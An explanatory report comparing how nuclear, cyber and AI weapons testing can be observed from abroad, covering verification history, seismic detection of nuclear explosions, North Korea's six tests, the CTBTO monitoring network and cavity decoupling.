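# Observable testing: nuclear weapons, cyber weapons and AI compared

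## What a weapons test is and what makes one visible from abroad

A weapons test is a trial run of a weapon or system to learn whether it works and what it does. Governments have watched each other test nuclear weapons, missiles and anti-satellite interceptors for decades, because such tests shake the ground, scatter debris or send out radio signals that instruments abroad can detect. On July 8, 1962, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon (equal in energy to 1.4 million tons of TNT) 400 kilometers above the Pacific. Foreign governments didn't need inspectors to know about this test, called Starfish Prime. It lit an artificial aurora visible from Hawaii, nearly 900 miles away, and damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit (Porteous, 2025, *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*).

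Tests are useful for arms control because they are visible from abroad. A government that cannot look inside a foreign laboratory may still be able to tell whether an explosion took place. Cyber weapons are harder to monitor because their makers can test them on cyber ranges, isolated computer networks that normally give outsiders nothing to measure. Where AI falls between nuclear and cyber weapons is an open question.

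In AI, a training run is the long computation that produces a model, and the largest runs use thousands of advanced chips. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, as happens whenever someone uses a chatbot. A capability evaluation is a trial of a finished or partly trained model to learn what it can do, for example whether it can find flaws in software. Only the evaluation is a test in the ordinary sense. A training run is closer to manufacturing, but it belongs in the comparison because of its large physical footprint. A government worried about foreign AI might watch for training runs much as governments now watch for nuclear explosions.

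### What tests are for

The purposes of nuclear testing are the best documented. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) lists the usual ones: to demonstrate that a country has the bomb, to try new designs, to check and maintain the existing stockpile, to improve safety, to see what an explosion does to military equipment, and to dig canals. Most American tests were for developing warheads for new missiles and aircraft, and each new warhead required at least half a dozen tests. *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (Garwin, 1997) gives about the same figure for the United States and a reported 22 tests per model for France.

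Checking old weapons accounted for much less of the testing. Fetter counted only one case in which a nuclear test uncovered a new problem in a stockpiled weapon; in the other cases, engineers already suspected a problem and used a test to assess it. Most upkeep has always been done without explosions. Garwin reported that in the 1990s American technicians took apart 11 weapons of each type every year and inspected the parts. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, took a different view in a brochure on its underground tests, calling them a final reliability check that reveals problems calculations and laboratory work miss.

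Part of this disagreement is about what a test provides. Fetter distinguished a weapon's reliability (how often it would work) from confidence (how strongly the people in charge believe it would work). Without tests, confidence can become higher or lower than reliability justifies. Because deterrence depends mostly on belief, a test can be valuable to a government even when engineers learn little from it.

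Other tests rehearse a weapon's use. Garwin described flights in which a crew releases a bomb or fires a missile with a dummy warhead. The weapon goes through every step it would in war, except that no explosive fires at the end. A ban on nuclear explosions does not prohibit these rehearsals.

The purpose of a test also affects how much the tester minds other countries detecting it. Fetter argued that every nuclear power except the United States held its first test as much to inform the world as to check the design. A test meant as a demonstration fails in that purpose if nobody detects it. A state that only wants to know whether its design works does not need publicity, and is the most likely to look for a less detectable way to find out.

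### Why a test ban is an unusual kind of arms limit

Most arms agreements limit objects, and someone then has to count them. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes how this worked under START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. The parties exchanged databases of weapons and their locations, notified each other when they moved them, and sent inspectors at short notice to check how many warheads a given missile carried. Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that this arrangement lasted thirteen years. Counting also fails if the parties never agree on what to count.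 The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped deployed warheads without defining them, so each side declared a number of its own choosing and neither could confirm the other's.

A test ban forbids an event, so verifying it requires establishing only whether the event happened, not counting or inspecting weapons. As Garwin stressed, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans only nuclear explosions, of any size above zero. It does not oblige the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, reduce their numbers or stop developing new ones, although he expected the lack of testing to hold development back severely. Setting the limit at zero also makes verification easier. A 1985 book from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concluded that treaties banning an activity outright are easier to check than treaties limiting it.

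The same book made the stronger claim that a ban on testing during development is often the most effective control available for weapons that are hard to find once a military has deployed them. Its example was the missile with several warheads that each fly to a separate target, which the superpowers developed in the 1960s. A missile in its silo looks much the same with one warhead or several, but a test flight that releases several warheads looks different, and SIPRI judged that verifying a ban on such flights would have been simple. After deployment, verification became extremely difficult, and two decades later inspectors were checking individual missiles under START.

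### Signatures, national technical means and adequate verification

A signature is a physical or digital trace of an activity that someone outside the site can measure. The aurora over Hawaii was one. States look for signatures mainly with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, operated without the other side's cooperation. Woolf pointed out that the United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty, because the systems also supply ordinary intelligence.

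Treaties have relied on national technical means since 1972 without defining them. SIPRI's 1985 chapter *Technology and politics* gives the American reason, which was that some of the systems were secret and a list that omitted them might have left them without legal protection. That protection is a promise not to interfere with the other side's monitoring systems. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such promises in a database of 33 arms control treaties, all in treaties between two states, so including one in an AI agreement among many states would be new.

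Testers control some signatures more than others. A country that sets off a bomb underground has much less control over the waves it sends through the rock than a country testing a missile has over its telemetry, the measurements of its own performance that the missile radios back to the engineers. The United States intercepted Soviet telemetry from land, sea and space and used it to estimate, among other things, how much weight a missile could carry. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt these signals, which hid the most informative part of the signature but not the launches themselves. The SALT II treaty of 1979 prohibited encryption where it impeded verification, but left the testing country to decide where that was, and accusations followed. START solved the problem by having the parties promise not to encrypt telemetry and to hand over tapes of it.

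The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that specialists avoid the word "verifiability" because it implies certainty, which no monitoring system can provide. They speak instead of adequacy, in grades of confidence from high to very low. Adequate verification is the level of remaining doubt about cheating that a government decides to accept. In the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which was also meant to catch violations that mattered only politically. Woolf found that the two standards sounded much alike when officials testified in favor of a treaty.

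The 1963 test ban talks, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) retells as a lesson for AI, show how political decisions about verification can be. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, though no seismologist had derived either number. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests.

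### Four questions to put to any kind of testing

Nuclear, cyber and AI testing differ so much that this report uses the same four questions to compare them. The questions draw on the arms control literature, though no treaty or author sets them out in this form.

- Can the developer skip the stage?
- Does the stage emit something that others can measure outside the site?
- Does that signature differ from the signatures of permitted activity?
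- Does it arrive early enough to act on?

Outsiders are in the best position when a developer cannot skip the testing stage and the other three answers are yes. One unfavorable answer can outweigh the others. For example, a developer who can do without a test may give outsiders no warning, even if the test would be conspicuous.

Whether a country can skip testing depends on how advanced its weapon is. Fetter reported wide agreement that a country could design and build a first-generation nuclear bomb, and have high confidence in it, without a test explosion. Sweden reportedly got as far as designing one in a secret project in the 1950s. Garwin was somewhat more cautious. He thought confidence would fall as designs grew more advanced, with very little left for an untested hydrogen bomb. So a test ban may not stop a country from building a crude first weapon, but it can still constrain later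 ones. Garwin also warned against assuming that newcomers must repeat the steps that earlier nuclear states took. A country that wants modern telecommunications today does not start with vacuum tubes, so someone watching for vacuum tube factories would learn nothing about its progress.

A measurable signature is also of limited use if innocent activity produces the same one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied this problem across 24 weapon technologies, from artillery to cyber weapons. They called a technology distinguishable if outsiders can easily tell its military use from its civilian use. Their rating depends on the technology's physical properties, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast an owner could turn a civilian version into a military one.

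Missile silos and biotechnology sit near opposite ends of this scale. A silo is large and fixed in place and has no civilian equivalent, so satellites can find it and analysts know what it is. A fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Vaynman and Volpe found weapons work in biotechnology hard to distinguish from other work on every count. The same microbe can serve medicine, defensive research or a weapon, the pharmaceutical industry uses the same equipment as a weapons program, and most state weapons programs were small and hidden among larger defensive projects. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no verification system, partly because of the technology and partly because of commercial secrecy and ordinary politics. The Soviet Union violated the convention in ways that other states struggled to detect.

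The difficulty of telling a military activity from a civilian one can change over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space rockets and military missiles, and a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 partly because Washington demanded inspections to tell them apart. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centers, and American negotiators no longer asked for inspections.

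Monitoring a test ban means distinguishing banned activity from permitted activity, which is not always the same as distinguishing military from civilian activity. Someone monitoring nuclear tests, for example, has to rule out earthquakes. Monitoring AI involves both distinctions, because the same cluster of chips can serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs.

The standard for adequate verification requires a warning early enough to allow a response. Nuclear testing meets this standard fairly well, at least for advanced designs, because if a warhead needs six tests, other countries can detect the program at the first. Daley doubted that AI monitoring would be useful if it caught a forbidden training run only after the developer had finished and copied the model. He thought that large runs could leave evidence while the computation was still going on.

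### Anti-satellite tests as a trial case

Anti-satellite tests are a good case for trying out the yardstick because they are simple and very visible. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the ground or an aircraft and smash a satellite. The State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

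Few weapons tests leave evidence that is easier to see from abroad than a destructive anti-satellite test, because the tester cannot hide or retrieve the debris. Sixteen destructive tests since 1968 have produced more than 6,300 pieces. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that China's January 2007 test alone left over 3,500 trackable pieces, more than 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later.

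The signature is also distinctive, because satellites do break up by accident, but not right after a missile is launched toward them. The weapons themselves are harder to identify, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to disable it. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban, and in one round the Soviet side wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of forbidden weapons. The United States and its allies later gave up trying to classify objects in space as weapons and turned to judging behavior. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes this shift, which led to the 2022 pledge.

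The weak point is that a country may be able to skip testing against a real satellite. The pledge still allows tests against simulated targets, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted, and in 2008 the United States destroyed a satellite with an interceptor built for missile defense. A country with good missile defenses may therefore have much of an anti-satellite weapon before it hits a satellite.

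The warning from a test can also come too late. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in anti-satellite tests, so a halt now would come after each had shown that its weapon could work. A halt would still prevent further tests from adding debris to orbit, and it might slow other countries that are developing these weapons. Some states oppose a halt even though compliance would be easy to check. When the UN General Assembly called for one in December 2022, 155 states voted in favor and nine against, and SpaceNews reported that China and Russia were among the nine.

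## How nuclear explosions are detected from abroad

A nuclear explosion heats, shakes and contaminates its surroundings, so what other countries can measure depends on where it takes place. In the air it produces a flash and a pressure wave, and in the sea it produces a sound that can cross an ocean. Underground it shakes the rock and may leak some radioactive gas. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* counts 2,058 explosions, and every one after 1980 was underground. Detection therefore now relies mostly on seismology, the study of waves in the ground.

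Governments watch for these signatures with national technical means and also share a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System. It belongs to the CTBTO, the Vienna organization preparing to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). Of the stations, 170 measure seismic waves, 80 measure radioactivity, 60 measure low-frequency sound in the air and 11 measure sound in the sea.

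### Light, sound and radioactive debris

A nuclear explosion in the air gives off two pulses of light. The first comes from the shock front, a shell of glowing, opaque air. As the shell expands and cools, it dims and then turns transparent, revealing hotter gas inside that produces a longer second pulse. Few natural events produce this double flash, and a test deep underground has no visible flash. The United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in October 1963, and later ones carried sensors for the double flash. The shared network has no satellites, so only the few states that can look for the flash from orbit monitor it.

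An explosion in the air produces infrasound, which is too low-pitched for people to hear and travels very far. An underground explosion can too, if it moves the surface. In *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues (2019) found distinctive infrasound signals 401 kilometers from that test and traced them to the heaving of the mountain above it.

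Sound carries even better in the sea, where a layer of water traps and guides it for thousands of kilometers, so eleven stations are enough for all the oceans. One of them was out of order until July 2026, when the CTBTO announced in *HA08 North repaired* (2026) that it had been repaired and that the network had full coverage of underwater sound for the first time.

Light, sound and shaking can show that something exploded, but only radioactivity can prove that the explosion was nuclear. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces radioactive solid particles and gases. Rock traps most of the particles from an underground test. Xenon is harder to contain because it is a noble gas, which hardly reacts with anything, and it can seep out through cracks days or weeks later. Monitoring stations pump large volumes of air through their equipment to look for radioactive xenon, especially xenon-133.

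Xenon-133 evidence also has weaknesses. The gas has a half-life of about five days, so a late leak may be too faint to measure. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it. When a station detects xenon, analysts have to use weather data to work out where the air came from. Gaebler and colleagues warned that early claims about the 2017 test had probably read too much into such measurements.

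### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Earthquakes are far more common than nuclear tests, and the two can look alike at first on a seismometer. But an explosion pushes rock outward in every direction at once, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other.

The ground carries several kinds of wave. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S waves shake it from side to side and arrive later. Both are body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along the outside. Explosions are better at producing P waves, and earthquakes produce relatively stronger S waves and surface waves (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017, *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*).

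Seismologists express the strength of each kind of wave as a magnitude, which is the logarithm of the largest movement on the record, corrected for distance. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) traces this method to a scale for southern California. An increase of one magnitude means the waves are about ten times as large. For example, University of Vienna (2017) seismologists found that the waves from North Korea's September 2017 test were nine times as large as those from its September 2016 test. The published magnitudes were 6.3 and 5.3.

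The standard way to recognize a large explosion is to compare its body-wave magnitude (mb) with its surface-wave magnitude (Ms). An explosion has weak surface waves for its mb. Kitov and Rozhkov list the network's figures for North Korea, where the 2017 test had an mb of 6.07 and an Ms of only 4.91. The gap was between 0.9 and 1.2 for all five tests with a measurable Ms.

Seismologists need another method for small events, because the surface waves fade before they reach distant stations. They compare P waves with S waves at high frequencies, using stations within several hundred kilometers. Kitov and Rozhkov applied this method to North Korea's six tests and six aftershocks, which were small later tremors near the test site. At each of the two network stations they used, the chance that any of the aftershocks belonged with the explosions was below 0.004 percent. They acknowledged that this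 result is less general than it sounds, because they compared the explosions only with tremors that the explosions had set off. Natural earthquakes in the same region may be harder to separate from explosions.

Depth also helps seismologists, mainly to rule out explosions. Many earthquakes start tens of kilometers down, deeper than anyone has ever drilled. Some P waves travel up from the source, bounce off the surface and arrive shortly after the direct ones, and seismologists use the delay to estimate the source's depth. Gaebler and colleagues used this method to estimate that the 2017 test was about 600 meters deep, with a plausible range of 400 to 800 meters. A shallow source could still be an earthquake, so seismologists combine depth with the other methods.

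Mining posed a different problem, because mining blasts are also explosions. In the early 1990s some specialists feared that they would overwhelm any network monitoring a test ban. Industrial countries were setting off about five million tons of chemical explosives a year, and a few hundred of the blasts used more than 1,000 tons each. If each blast had shaken the ground as strongly as a nuclear explosion of equal energy, seismologists would have recorded hundreds of events a year above magnitude 4.5 and several an hour between 3 and 3.5.

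Seismologists detect about a hundred times fewer chemical blasts than early predictions suggested. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, showed why. They gathered records of several hundred chemical explosions and found that typical mining and construction blasts were 1.5 to 2 magnitude units below the maximum for their size. Miners usually fire many small charges in sequence, which breaks rock well but produces weak seismic waves. A few mines still set off charges of several hundred tons that come within half a unit of the maximum, and Khalturin and colleagues thought these might need special attention under a test ban.

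### From magnitude to yield

Larger explosions make larger waves, so seismologists can estimate yield from magnitude. Khalturin and colleagues quote a formula for hard rock, which other researchers derived from Soviet tests near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y), with the yield Y in kilotons

A 1-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of 4.45, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For 150 kilotons the logarithm is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. Multiplying the yield by 150 raises the magnitude by only 1.6 units.

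Because magnitude rises slowly with yield in this formula, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield. If the measured magnitude is too high by 0.1, the estimate is more than a third too large. Differences in rock can cause even larger errors. For explosions below the water table at the Nevada Test Site, the corresponding formula is mb = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(Y), which gives 3.92 for 1 kiloton and 5.68 for 150. The ground under the geologically active western United States weakens seismic waves more than the old, stable rock under Kazakhstan does. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would estimate a yield of about 470 kilotons.

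Researchers are still refining these formulas. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derived a new one from explosions that the Soviet Union set off for civilian purposes. The study excluded explosions in cavities or near the surface, which transfer energy to the ground differently. Testers can use this difference to weaken the seismic waves by setting off a device in a large cavity, a method called decoupling.

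### How the treaties followed the instruments

Test ban talks began in the summer of 1958, when scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be verified. They recommended a network of about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships. They had very little data on underground tests, because the United States had carried out the first fully contained one, Rainier, only the year before. The first formula linking magnitude and yield was based on a series of chemical explosions and that single nuclear test, according to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*. Negotiators wanted the formula mainly to learn how many earthquakes a year would be as strong as an explosion of a given size, because each might be a false alarm.

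Further American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, which meant that more earthquakes had to be ruled out as possible explosions. The United States therefore asked for more inspections, and the Soviet Union suspected a political motive.

According to Khalturin and colleagues, the Soviet delegation at these talks reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion in 1960 had shaken the ground as much as 5 kilotons would under the conditions of Rainier. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped develop the theory of decoupling, refused to believe it because the Soviet side had "not given any confirmatory details". The claim now looks reasonable. The formulas in the same paper give about magnitude 4.5 for both 660 tons in hard rock under the best conditions and 5 kilotons in Nevada. Neither side knew at the time that the rock in the two countries was different.

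By early 1963 the two sides were arguing over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Daley notes that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and that inspectors could have served as spies. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August avoided the problem by banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where light, sound and fallout gave outsiders a good chance of detecting a violation without entering the country. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, stresses another reason for banning tests in these places, the protests against the damage that testing was doing to health and the environment.

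The treaty did more to move testing underground than to reduce it. By Fedchenko's count, the United States carried out 683 tests from 1964 onward and the Soviet Union 494, all underground. France and China had not signed, and continued to test in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to hold no underground test above 150 kilotons. Each side now had to estimate the yields of the other's tests as well as detect them, and it had to do so mostly from seismic waves that had passed through rock it had never been allowed to sample. American analysts corrected for the difference in rock between Nevada and Semipalatinsk, but specialists disagreed for years about how large the correction should be. If the correction was too small, legal Soviet tests looked like violations. During the Reagan administration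 the treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalls in an article in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*.

The two governments settled the matter with the Joint Verification Experiments of August and September 1988, in which American specialists measured a nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk and Soviet specialists measured one in Nevada. They put a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the end as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield without any assumption about distant rock. Seismologists could then compare this yield with the magnitude that stations abroad had recorded. The results supported those who had argued for a large correction. In 1990 the governments signed a new protocol that allowed measurements on site, and the treaty entered into force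 that December.

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from East and West to design a worldwide system for exchanging data. The group tested the system in three large international trials, the last of which began in 1995. Daley notes that this work took two decades and that negotiators later built its ideas into the 1996 treaty. When governments wanted a complete ban, they could start from a monitoring system that scientists from both sides had already used together.

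Hall reports that the UN General Assembly voted unanimously in November 1993 to start negotiating a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The talks opened in Geneva two months later. China and France strained them by announcing that they needed more tests first. The Geneva conference could act only by consensus, and India blocked the final text in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10 by 158 votes to three.

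Because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, enforcing it doesn't require estimating their yields. The harder task now is detecting very small explosions, since a banned test can be as small as the tester chooses.

### North Korea's six tests

Only North Korea is known to have tested nuclear weapons since 1998. Its tests are the best evidence of how well the network works, because North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts none of the network's stations.

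The magnitudes below are the network's own, taken from Kitov and Rozhkov. The yields are 2018 estimates by Yao and colleagues, which the data page *North Korea Nuclear Tests* reproduces. The last column draws on Fedchenko and on the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

| Date | Magnitude (mb) | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2006 | 4.08 | 0.5 | Found in Canada two weeks later |
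| May 25, 2009 | 4.51 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | None reported |
| February 12, 2013 | 4.92 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | Found in Japan and Russia about 55 days later |
| January 6, 2016 | 4.82 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | None reported |
| September 9, 2016 | 5.09 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | None reported |
| September 3, 2017 | 6.07 | 109 ± 49 | Ambiguous |

The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, in 2006, although the network was only about 60 percent complete and the explosion was well under a kiloton. A station in Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 kilometers away, detected radioactive xenon from the explosion. In 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded that year's test, and the CTBTO sent data to its member states before North Korea announced it.

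North Korea's 2017 test shows how quickly other countries can learn of an explosion. The seismic waves took 11 minutes to reach Norway, 7,360 kilometers away, according to NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) gives the rest of the timetable. The first automatic detection used 36 seismic stations and put the magnitude at 5.8. Member states received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. Two days after the test, analysts published a reviewed magnitude of 6.1 and narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometers, which is within the 1,000 square kilometers that the treaty allows inspectors to search.

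Seismologists could place the tests much more precisely relative to one another, because waves from nearly the same spot take nearly the same path to each station. Gaebler and colleagues found that the last five tests lay within 400 meters of a common center. Satellite radar images from before and after the 2017 test showed that the mountain's peak had sunk and that about 35 hectares of its flank had moved by several meters. A second tremor followed eight and a half minutes after the explosion, and the CTBTO later concluded that it was consistent with the collapse of the underground cavity.

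Estimates of the yield varied much more. Fedchenko lists assessments from 50 kilotons to 1 megaton, with American, Norwegian, Swedish and Chinese ones between 100 and 200 kilotons. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, later estimated about 250 kilotons. Gaebler and colleagues calculated about 400 but thought this might be too high, because the shape of the mountain and echoes from the surface had probably strengthened the waves. The CTBTO, which rarely gives yields, offered a range of 100 to 600 kilotons, according to the radio station KGOU (2017). Agencies also reported different magnitudes, from 5.7 to 6.3. With the hard-rock formula above, that difference alone changes the estimated yield from 46 to 293 kilotons.

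The formula is less accurate for some of the smaller tests. For the 2009 test, the network's magnitude of 4.51 gives a yield of little more than 1 kiloton, while the published estimate is 7.7. A formula from one test site has to be recalibrated before anyone can rely on it at another, and nobody has been able to do that in North Korea as the superpowers did for each other in 1988. The resulting uncertainty about yield hardly matters for a treaty that bans every explosion, but it would matter a great deal for one that bans only explosions above a set yield.

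Seismic records also cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, and only North Korea's 2006 and 2013 tests left xenon that confirmed it. After the 2017 test, South Korea reported xenon-133 in local samples, while the CTBTO found raised levels but could not link them to the test. Gaebler and colleagues thought that xenon detected at a Russian station in October 2017 might have been a delayed leak. Governments have still accepted the other tests as nuclear, with good reason. North Korea announced them, and faking one would have meant secretly packing thousands of tons of chemical explosives into a mountain and firing them all at once. Khalturin and colleagues noted that even a single contained chemical blast of a few hundred tons is very unusual.

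North Korea's 2017 test was easy to detect, but it is harder to tell what kind of bomb it was. North Korea claimed it was a hydrogen bomb, and most commentators found that plausible. Fedchenko points out that the seismic waves indicate only the size of the explosion. The yield does not settle the question, because the United States once reached about 500 kilotons with a bomb that used fission alone. Analysts would have needed particles of debris, and no one has reported that any escaped.

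Small tremors have continued at North Korea's nuclear test site, with more than 20 between January and October 2021, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). Nearly all such tremors are below magnitude 3, and only two of the monitoring network's stations, in Russia and South Korea, are close enough to register them. The network can detect much weaker events in some parts of the world than in others because its sensitivity depends heavily on the distance to the nearest stations.

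### A working network for a treaty not in force

Thirty years after the General Assembly vote, the treaty has 188 signatures but has not legally taken effect. It cannot do so until 44 named states with nuclear facilities have all ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about whether anyone could verify it.

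Member states already pay to run the monitoring network in preparation for the treaty. The network is about 90 percent complete, roughly the share that the CTBTO reported in *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). The CTBTO now adds stations one at a time. On October 5, 2026, it certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, the last station that the United States had promised to build. The engineers had to run it on solar power and batteries, although the network requires each station to be online at least 98 percent of the time.

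Funding is a more immediate worry than engineering. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that the organization's budget was frozen in nominal terms and that some countries were behind on their payments. The European Union called for the monitoring network to remain a priority. If a station went unrepaired and the network missed data as a result, a violator would have a better chance of hiding a test.

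Because the treaty is not in force, no country has to admit inspectors to a suspicious site. If it were, a member could request an inspection, which the organization's Executive Council would have to approve. Inspectors could then search the area indicated by the seismic data for cracks, collapsed ground, aftershocks and leaking gas. The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions, which distant stations may be unable to confirm. The United States has recently accused China and Russia of conducting such explosions.

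The CTBTO rehearses such inspections anyway. It has held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014 and, most recently, in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026. The organizers shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The inspection teams had to search about 900 square kilometers of the Erongo region for sites the organizers had planted, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

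Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, described the exercise to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. One team played the inspectors, another the country under inspection, and others the governments that had asked for the search. The organizers used no nuclear material. Floyd said the realism was useful because planning on paper cannot anticipate everything.

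## Nuclear tests that are too small or too well hidden to confirm

The CTBTO's network can identify a nuclear explosion only above a certain size, which *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) puts at about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. That corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2 in the hard-rock formula. Floyd said in New York in April that the organization was "way less confident" about anything smaller, the news outlet Rudaw reported. A state could therefore violate the treaty with a small explosion that the network might be unable to confirm.

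### Registering a tremor and identifying an explosion

Other published limits are lower than Floyd's. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 tons worldwide and less in some regions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by two specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, who thought the network might detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

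The figures probably differ partly because they measure different things. Registering a tremor is easier than locating it, and locating it is easier than showing that it was an explosion. Floyd's figure is for identifying events that look like nuclear tests. The network registers many tremors far below that level but cannot identify their causes.

Coverage also varies by region. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) examined the network's catalog for a large area around Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. The catalog lists more than 5,000 events there between 2003 and 2025. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the count should keep rising as magnitude falls. Below about magnitude 4.0, the count fell increasingly short of this trend, which means the standard analysis misses many real events.

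Seismologists can detect some of these tests by comparing new recordings with stored recordings of earlier events. Two events at nearly the same place produce waves of nearly the same shape, and a computer can find a familiar shape in noise that would hide an unfamiliar one. Kitov reports that this method can lower the detection limit by a factor of ten, and that in trials it added 50 to 70 percent more events to the network's catalog. The method needs an earlier event close by, within several kilometers for the nearer stations, which is why the estimates for known test sites are so low.

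A lower detection limit also leaves more events to explain. Kitov reprocessed three days of data from June 2020 for the region around Lop Nor and found 30 possible events, where the official catalog had one. Twenty of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested mining and other industry. An analyst would still have to check each of the 30.

### What a cavity does to the signal

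In an ordinary underground test, the device sits in close contact with the rock and much of the shock wave passes into it. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large chamber, which spreads the pressure over a wide wall. The rock moves less, and distant seismometers record a smaller event. The United States tried this in the Sterling test, in a Mississippi salt dome, and the Soviet Union tried it at its Azgir site.

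The US National Academies assessed decoupling in a 2012 report on the test ban. According to Liang, the report gave the greatest reduction on record as a factor of 70, in salt, and expected only 20 to 40 in other rock. Long, tunnel-like chambers reduced the signal by a factor of only 5 to 10 in experiments with chemical explosives, as Kitov notes. With the hard-rock formula, these factors have the following effect on a 1-kiloton explosion:

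| Setting | Reduction factor | Apparent yield (tons) | Magnitude (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In contact with hard rock | None | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Tunnel-like chamber | 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 | 3.7 to 3.9 |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 | 25 to 50 | 3.2 to 3.5 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 14 | 3.1 |

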